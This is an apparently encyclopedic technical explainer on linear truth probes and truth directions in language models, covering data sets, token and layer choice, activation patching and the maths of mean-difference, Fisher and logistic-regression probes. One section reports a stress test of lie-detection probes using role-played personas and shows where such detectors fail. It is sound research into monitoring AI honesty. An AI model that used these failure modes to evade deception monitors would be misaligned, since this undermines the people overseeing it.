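# Linear probes and single directions for finding truth in language models

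## What truth probes and truth directions are

A truth probe is a classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and labels the statement the model has just processed as true or false. A truth direction is a vector in the space of those internal states along which true statements lie mostly towards one end and false statements mostly towards the other. The simplest probes consist of a truth direction and a cut-off point, so the two terms overlap. Language models produce false sentences in the same confident wording as true ones, and a reliable probe could flag the false ones. Truth probes and directions are also of scientific interest because nobody can tell in advance whether a network trained only to predict text will learn to sort statements by their truth.

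### From a statement to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Papers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer the hidden state or the activation. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a sentence can depend on the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives this account of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language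 models.

LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A ten-token statement therefore yields 320 vectors. Researchers usually keep one of them, often the vector at the last word or the full stop in a middle layer, and so represent the statement as a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

To get a verdict they take a direction *d*, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and compute its dot product with the hidden state *h*. That means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

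*s* = *h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ

The score *s* increases as the point lies further along *d*. The classifier outputs "true" if *s* exceeds a threshold and "false" otherwise. Points whose score equals the threshold form a flat boundary at right angles to *d*, which is why researchers call such a classifier a linear probe.

An invented example with hidden states of only two numbers and the direction (2, 1) shows the arithmetic:

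| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (1, 1) | 3 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | true | (1, 0) | 2 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (−1, 1) | −1 |

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly. With the threshold at 0, the probe wrongly labels the Chicago statement true and gets the other three right, so its accuracy is 75 percent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The table contains four pairs of a true and a false statement, and the true one scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. Only the threshold is wrong, and moving it to 1.5 raises the accuracy to 100 percent. If the Toronto statement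 had scored 0.5, below Chicago, the AUROC would have been 0.75 and no threshold would have labeled more than three statements correctly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the order is reversed, and changing the sign of every number in *d* corrects this.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A single direction can track truth only if the model arranges its hidden states suitably. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks do this by representing features of their input as directions in activation space. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 with this formulation. A feature can be any property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one hidden state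 has a position along thousands of directions at once, so truth would be one of many features sharing the same vector. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a testable version of the hypothesis, in which the dot product of the hidden state with the direction should rise steadily with the presence of the property.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims of different strength, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it stands for a family of hypotheses. The important distinction for truth is that a probe may separate true from false statements even if there is no consistent direction that one could use to manipulate the model. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about concepts in general.

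In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 4,000 points under practically any labelling, even a random one. A probe's high accuracy on the statements used to compute it is therefore almost no evidence that it tracks truth. Researchers instead test it on a held-out set of labelled statements that they didn't use to compute the direction or choose the layer. A harder test is transfer, which is performance on a topic, sentence form or task other than the one used to compute the direction. For example, researchers might compute a probe from statements about cities and test it on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

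### Fitted probes and mean differences

Most papers obtain the vector in one of two ways. The first is to fit a probe, using an optimisation procedure, usually logistic regression, that adjusts the numbers in the vector until the scores separate the labelled statements as well as possible. The second is to take a mean difference, which is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones, and requires no optimisation. Both methods produce a vector with the same number of components and apply it through the same dot product.

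Logistic regression and the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements can give noticeably different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated property then affects how statements score along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its vector to cancel this effect, which improves classification, but the tilted vector no longer points along the model's own truth direction. The mean difference still does, provided the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements. If the true statements were about better-known cities than the false ones, the mean difference would point partly along a direction for fame.

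An early comparison in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the choice of method matters. The researchers looked for a direction for utility, roughly how desirable a described situation is, in a LLaMA-2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing its direction inside the model changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The mean difference performed best across all the tests combined. Because the comparison tested utility, it doesn't establish whether the same is true of truth directions.

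Some summaries don't use labels. The first principal component, for example, is the single direction along which the hidden states vary most. Other methods keep several directions. Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to their first and found that it still beat chance, from which they inferred that truth occupies a subspace of more than one dimension. But a second probe can beat chance even if the model has a single direction for truth. If the first probe isn't parallel to the difference between the class averages, part of that difference lies at right angles to the probe, and the second probe can pick it up. Statements containing "not" provide better evidence for several directions, because many single-direction probes fail on them.

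### What "truth" covers

In most of this research, "truth" means the factuality of simple declarative sentences. Marks and Tegmark give "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" as a true example and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" as a false one. Their definition excludes correct answers to questions, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it. It also excludes insincere opinions and falsehoods that a model produces because the user asked for a wrong answer. Because simple, uncontroversial facts are also widely believed, their statements can't be used to distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for common belief.

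Honesty differs from truthfulness. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. A model that repeats an error it learned from its training text is therefore honest but untruthful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, define honesty as a combination of self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (conveying that knowledge faithfully). Both definitions assume that a model has something like beliefs or knowledge of its own, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, describes attributing beliefs to them as a matter of debate.

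The labels for a truth probe come from an atlas or a dictionary, which avoids part of that debate. But the probe can still recover only facts that the model learned in training, so researchers choose facts that very probably appeared in its training data.

### Azaria and Mitchell's experiment

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a data set that many later papers reused. It has 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled sentence templates from tables. A true statement paired an item with its own property ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one used the property from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

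They fed each statement to two models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token in five of the 32 layers. Their classifier, called SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers. It could draw curved boundaries, so its success could not by itself show that a truth direction existed. In each round, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. For LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 92 percent on cities to 69 percent on chemical elements. When they randomly shuffled the labels, the classifier reached 62.5 percent on its own training data, compared with 86.4 percent with the real labels, so it was finding some pattern related to truth.

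Both headline averages are for the best of the five layers, chosen using the test results, so they are somewhat optimistic. The averages for the other layers were as low as 64 percent for OPT-6.7b and 71 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. *LUMOS* (2026), which reuses the method to trace what models have learned from their training data, picks the layer by AUROC on a separate development set.

Accuracy was lower on sentences the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b generate 245 factual statements, and the probe on the best layer classified 64 percent of them correctly, although its AUROC was 0.76. Much of the problem was the threshold, as in the invented example above. Raising it from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value estimated on 30 percent of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71 percent.

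Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical figures on the original statements. They then had the models answer trivia questions, and trained and tested the classifier on those answers. Average accuracy was only 55 to 59 percent, depending on the model and layer. The task was hard because they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. The model may have no settled answer to such questions for a probe to find, but these are also the cases in which a user would most want a warning.

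### The recurring questions

The experiment mainly tests whether a probe can classify facts it was not trained on. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when it produces text, because a probe can find a pattern in a hidden state that later layers don't use. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, in which researchers shift the hidden state along the direction and record whether the model's answers change.

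Azaria and Mitchell thought a model's internal state reveals more than its output does, because OPT-6.7b was only about 54 percent accurate when they prompted it with labelled examples and asked for a verdict. The probability the model assigned to a sentence was no better a guide to its truth. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", while the probe scored them 0.03 and 0.62. But OPT-6.7b was poor at following instructions. When they asked GPT-4, a much stronger model, about the 245 generated sentences, it got 84 percent right, well above anything the probe achieved. How much a probe adds depends heavily on the model and on how well one questions it.

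### Early history

The founding papers date from 2022 and 2023 and studied models that are small by 2026 standards. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction without using labels. They paired each yes-no question with both answers and required the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one. Averaged over five models and ten data sets, their method reached 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported average accuracies of 71 to 83 percent. Li and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a subunit of the attention mechanism, in LLaMA-7B. Their best probe classified 83.3 percent of question-and-answer pairs correctly. They reported a gap of 40 percent between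 probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, although judging a given answer is easier than composing one. Zou and colleagues used principal components to extract directions for truthfulness and honesty, often from a few dozen examples or fewer, and used the honesty directions to change what models wrote. Marks and Tegmark compared the mean difference with fitted probes on LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. In the larger models, the mean difference transferred to new topics about as well as the probes did, and shifting hidden states along it usually had a stronger effect on the model's verdicts.

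## Choosing the statements, the token and the layer

Before computing a truth direction, researchers choose which statements to give the model and which token and layer to record the hidden state from. These choices can matter more than the method of computing the direction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) raised a probe's AUROC on one test from 0.628 to 0.980 by changing the training statements, the format and the token, while using logistic regression throughout.

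### The true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark assembled data sets that several later papers reuse. Each curated set has a fixed topic and sentence template, and covers facts the models very probably know. The three sets they adapted from earlier work are more varied and less tidy. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) count 1,496 statements in the cities set and 354 in the Spanish one.

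| Set | Example | Label | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia. | false | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | true | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false | 1,980 |
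| Smaller than | Fifty-two is smaller than sixty-seven. | true | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Lima is in Peru and that the city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that the city of Lima is in Peru or that the city of Hanoi is in Poland. | true | 1,500 |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | true | 1,200 |
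| CommonClaim | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | true | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity. | false | 31,960 |

The last three sets are uncurated. GPT-3 wrote the CommonClaim statements and people labelled them. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements on which the labellers agreed, but these can still be ambiguous. For example, a botanist and a cook could disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. They also made a set of likely and unlikely texts, to separate truth from probability.

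For the cities set, Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from a geographical database and left out city-states and cities that share a name. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. If they had drawn all countries equally often, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the country's name. For the Spanish set, Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with several acceptable translations.

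The number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, of which exactly half make a true statement. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because an earlier LLaMA model represented the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty. Size would have dominated their plots of the hidden states if they had included small numbers.

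If the two halves of a conjunction are independent and each is true with probability 1/2, the whole is true only a quarter of the time. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew the halves independently but made each true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both are true half the time. For disjunctions they used a probability of about 0.29.

### Templates, balance and opposites

A fixed template keeps grammar and subject nearly constant, so truth accounts for more of the variation among the hidden states. But a direction computed from one template may work only for that template, which is why the collection contains several. Equal numbers of true and false statements make accuracy easy to interpret. If 90 percent of the statements were true, a classifier that always answered "true" would be 90 percent accurate.

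Topics need balancing too. Bürger and colleagues used six topics and added negations, conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations for each, which made 36 sets. They computed their directions from the same number of statements per topic, because true and false statements about cities remained separable even after they had removed the two truth-related directions common to all topics. Some features evidently correlate with truth only in statements about cities, and a direction computed from those statements alone can pick them up.

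Including opposite statements helps separate truth from text probability, which go together in almost any list of plain facts. In the cities set, for example, a true statement is usually also probable text, because names like "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. It was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated sets, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Combining each set with its negations largely cancels the correlation. The same reasoning applies to "larger than" and "smaller than", where swapping the word reverses the truth of the statement without changing the numbers in it.

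These sets test recall of one or two facts at a time. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) adds statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and equations with up to three operations. The false equations are off by at most ten, so that a wrong answer isn't obvious from its size.

### Activation patching

A short statement produces hundreds of hidden states. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of them affect the model's answer. They copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes.

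Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with two worked examples, a statement placing Tokyo in Japan, marked TRUE, and one placing Hanoi in Poland, marked FALSE. The prompt then continues "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the model has to supply the next word. A second prompt is identical except that it has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the final statement true. The procedure has four steps:

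1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state at every token in every layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but at one token in one layer replace the hidden state with the saved one from the same position. The later layers compute their updates from the replacement.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), the log probability of "TRUE" as the next word minus that of "FALSE".
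4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of token and layer.

Suppose the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.1 and "FALSE" 0.8 on the unaltered Chicago prompt. The natural log of the first probability minus that of the second is about −2.1. If replacing a hidden state with a copied one changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference rises to about +0.7, so the copied state contained information that moved the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

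Replacing hidden states before the city's name cannot have any effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of hidden states with a large effect. The first group lies over the city's name and probably represents the city itself, so replacing it amounts to swapping the name. The second directly encodes the model's answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted these hidden states straight into next-word probabilities, the top words were variants of "true". The third group lies between the other two, over the last token of the statement and the full stop after it. By then the attention mechanism has been able to combine information about the city and the country, and Marks and Tegmark proposed that these states store whether the statement is true.

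They took the hidden states at the full stop from the last layer in this middle group (layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B). In the probing experiments, they left out the worked examples, so the model had no cue to judge truth.

Patching shows where relevant information is stored, but not what that information is. The Toronto hidden state differs from the Chicago one in everything that depends on the city, including how closely the city is associated with Canada. Replacing the whole vector transfers all of these differences.

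### The last word, the full stop or the whole text

The full stop has a practical advantage over the last word, since it is the same token in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the main differences among hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. However, the hidden state at the full stop isn't always a good summary of the statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, patching at the full stop had a strong effect for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

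Different final tokens can also distort a comparison between prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction changes when a statement is embedded in a question about its correctness. Their bare statements ended in a full stop and their questions in a colon, so they repeated the experiment with a full stop in both. The results were consistent in the layers where truth directions appear, so the punctuation didn't cause the change.

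Whether to use one token or combine several depends on the data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token separated true from false answers better than the maximum over all tokens in all three models tested. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token with averages over tokens on several kinds of truthfulness data, and chose averages for Llama-3.3-70B.

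Generated text poses a further problem because it may ramble or repeat itself before it stops. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) got consistently better results at detecting false answers from the end of the first generated sentence than from the last generated token. The best position can also differ between models. In work on models' preferences, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used held-out data to choose the token, which was the one that closes the user's message for a Gemma model and the last token of the prompt for a Qwen model.

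### Choosing the layer

Bürger and colleagues chose a layer by a quicker method than patching, one that needs only the hidden states and their labels. For each layer, they divided the between-class variance (how far apart the average true and false hidden states are) by the within-class variance (how much the hidden states of statements with the same label differ). The ratio was highest in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the same ratio because Marks and Tegmark's observation that truth emerges in "early-middle layers" doesn't identify a specific layer.

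The best layer probably depends on the kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of their tasks and found that it peaked at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4, while probes for arithmetic needed much later layers.

Most researchers who compare layers by probe performance use validation data, which are labelled statements kept separate from those used to compute the direction and those used for the final test. A common alternative is cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the training statements into five parts, compute a direction from four, measure its AUROC on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for mean-difference probes in all 32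 layers and takes the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. Its procedure also accounts for which examples form a pair. This matters for truth probes too, because the training and validation parts are not independent if one contains "The city of Lima is in Peru" and the other contains its false counterpart.

Validation data that resemble the training data too closely can still lead to a bad choice of layer. In layers 4 to 10, the city probes of Poulis and colleagues did very well on held-out affirmative statements, but they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. Someone who validated only on affirmative statements about cities could easily pick one of those layers. Von Klinski and colleagues had a similar problem with two deception probes from earlier work. The validation rule selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, where both probes performed weakly on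 most tests, so the researchers used a separate set of role-played lies to choose later layers.

Choosing the layer by its score on the test data inflates the reported accuracy because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a probe in each of 32 layers has a true accuracy of 70 percent and the test set has 100 statements. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would average around 79 percent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

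Choosing the layer on test data inflates a probe's measured accuracy. For language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes what models represent about the characters in words, found an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation can be much larger in models of brain-wave recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data.

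Fixing the layer in advance avoids the problem. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer at about 44 percent of each model's depth. In a later check, its AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. Their models all had 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to much larger ones. Wang and colleagues also avoid labels. They estimate how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy in each layer, and choose the layer where that number first reaches a lasting peak. Their method found good layers for detecting false answers, but they tested it with small neural networks rather than linear probes.

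### A stress test with role-played personas

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether truth probes work when a model plays a character who denies established facts. They instructed three models to act as 15 characters, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each of 1,486 questions, they kept one correct answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant and one false answer it gave in character, for a total of 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant, even if it agreed with the character's beliefs.

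In this form the test has a loophole. Every false answer follows an instruction to play a character and every correct one doesn't, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which they placed both answers after the character's instruction. They also built three sets in which some other property points away from the truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that rewards wrong answers, after which a wrong answer is more probable than a right one.
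- **Persona belief.** The instruction describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. If the rule requires square brackets, the correct sum appears in round ones.

The original truth probe was a logistic regression trained on the city and Spanish statements and their negations. On Llama 3.3 70B its AUROC was 0.628 on the answers under their own instructions, not far above chance. The researchers then changed the design step by step:

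| Probe design | Own instructions | Same persona instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at the statement's last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| At the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| With chat formatting added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| With forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
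| With chemical symbols as a third topic | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Moving the probe to the end-of-turn token, which closes a message in a chat, accounts for most of the gain on personas. Chat formatting, which presents the training statements as the assistant's replies to requests for a fact, improved the results on likelihood and persona belief, but not on the personas themselves.

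For the forced-opposite questions, the researchers told the model to always answer "No" and then asked questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. They trained the probe on both possible answers, labelling "Yes" as true even though it disobeys the instruction. The model put more than 99 percent of the two answers' combined probability on the obedient but wrong one. Truth therefore conflicts with both likelihood and compliance in these examples, and adding them to the training data raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising after such training. The improvement on personas is better evidence, since the training data contain no personas.

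The researchers repeated only part of the ablation on the other two models, testing the original probe, an intermediate version with both the end-of-turn token and chat formatting, and the final probe. On Gemma 3 27B, with both answers under the persona instruction, the original scored 0.823, the intermediate version 0.668 and the final one 0.900. On Gemma 4 31B, the scores were 0.626, 0.215 and 0.988. Changing the token and format thus made the probe worse on both models in this test, while the final design did well on all three models. The final probe was still weaker in some cases, such as the wizard on Gemma 3, where its AUROC was 0.693.

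The loophole in the first version of the test also inflated other probes' scores. One of these probes records the hidden state after asking the model "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 it scored a perfect 1.000 with each answer under its own instruction, but 0.171 with both under the persona instruction. Inserting answers that the model wouldn't have given in that context probably doesn't explain the drop alone, because on Llama the same kind of probe scored 0.991 with both answers under the ordinary assistant instruction, compared with 0.328 under the persona instruction.

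### Faults in the data and their symptoms

Most faults in the data go unnoticed when the test statements share them. The symptoms below usually appear only on a test set that was built differently, or in a comparison designed to expose the fault.

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Some final words occur mostly in true statements | Hidden states cluster by final word, and true and false statements with the same ending get similar scores |
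| All statements are affirmative | AUROC falls towards 0 on the negated versions |
| One topic supplies most of the statements | AUROC is high on that topic and much lower on others |
| True statements are also the more probable text | False statements score higher wherever they are the more probable ones |
| The instruction before an answer reveals its label | The score collapses when true and false answers follow the same instruction |
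| Correct answers always obey the instructions | AUROC falls towards 0 when the correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
| The wording gives away the label | A classifier that sees only the words, without the model's hidden states, does about as well |
| Facts are ambiguous or unknown to the model | Even a probe trained on the same set does poorly on its held-out statements |
| Statements about the same item are in both training and test data | The score drops when all statements about an item stay on one side of the split |
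| The test statements also served to choose the layer | The score drops on newly collected statements |

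## Computing the direction, from class averages to a fitted probe

Once researchers have chosen the statements, the token and the layer, they have a list of hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, each with a label *y* that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Most papers use one of five methods to turn this list into a direction *d*. Three of them, the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression, use the labels, while the first principal component and contrast-consistent search find a direction without using the labels.

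### The mean difference

Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. The mean difference, δ, is

*d* = δ = μ₁ − μ₀

For the four invented statements about Tokyo, Toronto, Chicago and Hanoi, the average is (1, 0.5) for the true statements and (−0.5, 1) for the false ones, so δ = (1.5, −0.5). The two true statements score 1 and 1.5 along δ, and the two false ones score −0.5 and −2.

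A classifier also needs a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tests truth probes on medical questions, sets it halfway between the average scores of the two classes. In the invented example those averages are 1.25 and −1.25, so the threshold is 0 and all four statements are classified correctly. This is weak evidence that the probe works, because the direction was computed from the same four statements.

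The recipe has no settings to tune, but it ignores how widely the statements scatter around their averages, and in which directions.

### The Fisher discriminant

Scatter matters because a direction with a large gap between the class averages can still be a poor classifier if statements with the same label spread widely along it. The within-class covariance matrix records this spread:

*S* = 1/(*n* − 2) · Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − μ)(*h*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ

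Here μ is the average of the class that statement *i* belongs to. The matrix has one row and one column for each dimension of the hidden state. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension among statements with the same label, and the other entries show how strongly two dimensions vary together.

Along a direction *d*, the class averages lie *d* · δ apart and the variance within a class is *d*ᵀ*Sd*. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises the ratio

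(*d* · δ)² / *d*ᵀ*Sd*

and the solution is *d* = *S*⁻¹δ, up to length.

A change of coordinates shows why. Multiplying every hidden state by *S*^(−1/2), called whitening, gives a cloud of points with variance 1 in every direction. No direction is noisier than any other, so the best one is the difference between the whitened class means, *S*^(−1/2)δ. The score of a whitened state along it is (*S*^(−1/2)δ) · (*S*^(−1/2)*h*) = δᵀ*S*⁻¹*h*, which is the score of the original state along *S*⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark explain the discriminant this way and treat it as a corrected version of the mean difference.

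### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each class. The class averages differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both dimensions have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second dimension might track how well known the city in a statement is, which is unrelated to whether the statement is true.

The mean difference is (1, 0). The discriminant is

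*S*⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

which points the same way as (1, −0.9), 42 degrees from the mean difference.

To get the AUROC, take the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one. This quantity has mean *d* · δ and variance 2*d*ᵀ*Sd*, and the AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ(*d* · δ / √(2*d*ᵀ*Sd*))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For the mean difference, *d* · δ and *d*ᵀ*Sd* are both 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. For the discriminant, *d* · δ is still 1 but the variance is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the AUROC is Φ(1.62) = 0.95.

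The second dimension alone carries no information about truth, since its average is the same in both classes. But its noise is strongly correlated with the noise in the first dimension, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first removes 81 percent of the noise variance without narrowing the gap between the classes. Suppose the true and false class averages are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and a false statement lies at (0.7, 1.2). Its score along the mean difference is 0.7, which is on the true side of 0. Its score along the discriminant is 0.7 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.38, so the statement is correctly classified as false.

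This works only while the correlation holds. The table gives the AUROC of the same two directions on new data where only the correlation has changed.

| Direction | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Discriminant (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If the correlation vanishes, the discriminant adds noise because it subtracts something unrelated to the original noise. If the correlation reverses, the subtraction amplifies the original noise. The mean difference doesn't use the second dimension, so its AUROC stays at 0.76 in both cases, but doubling the variance of the first dimension would lower it to 0.69.

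A new topic or sentence form could easily change such correlations, so the discriminant is the better choice when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, but it is risky otherwise.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that the statement is true,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*h* · *d* + *b*))

where the number *b* sets the threshold. An optimiser then adjusts *d* and *b* to minimise the cost

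*J* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + (α/2)‖*d*‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. A true statement with *p* = 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with *p* = 0.1 contributes 2.30. The second part, an L2 penalty, increases with the length of *d*, and α controls its weight.

The settings used to fit a probe affect the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes its settings in unusual detail, for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run lets the model answer a question correctly. The procedure first rescales every dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a few high-variance dimensions don't dominate. It then tries eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and picks the one with the highest AUROC in cross-validation that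 excludes the test questions.

Logistic regression looks quite unlike the discriminant, but under ideal conditions it finds the same direction. Assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance *S*. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a statement is true equal the log density of its hidden state among true statements, minus the log density among false ones, plus a constant for how common true statements are. Apart from a constant that is the same for both classes, the two log densities are

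−½(*h* − μ₁)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*h* − μ₁) and −½(*h* − μ₀)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*h* − μ₀)

Multiplied out, both contain the term −½*h*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*h*, which cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

log odds = *h* · *S*⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) + constant

Logistic regression assumes log odds of exactly this form, *h* · *d* + *b*. With unlimited data and no penalty, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which requires *d* = *S*⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark prove the same result by whitening the data first. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score has a higher AUROC under these assumptions. If the covariances of the two classes differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel, so the best boundary is curved and the two methods may find different flat approximations to it.

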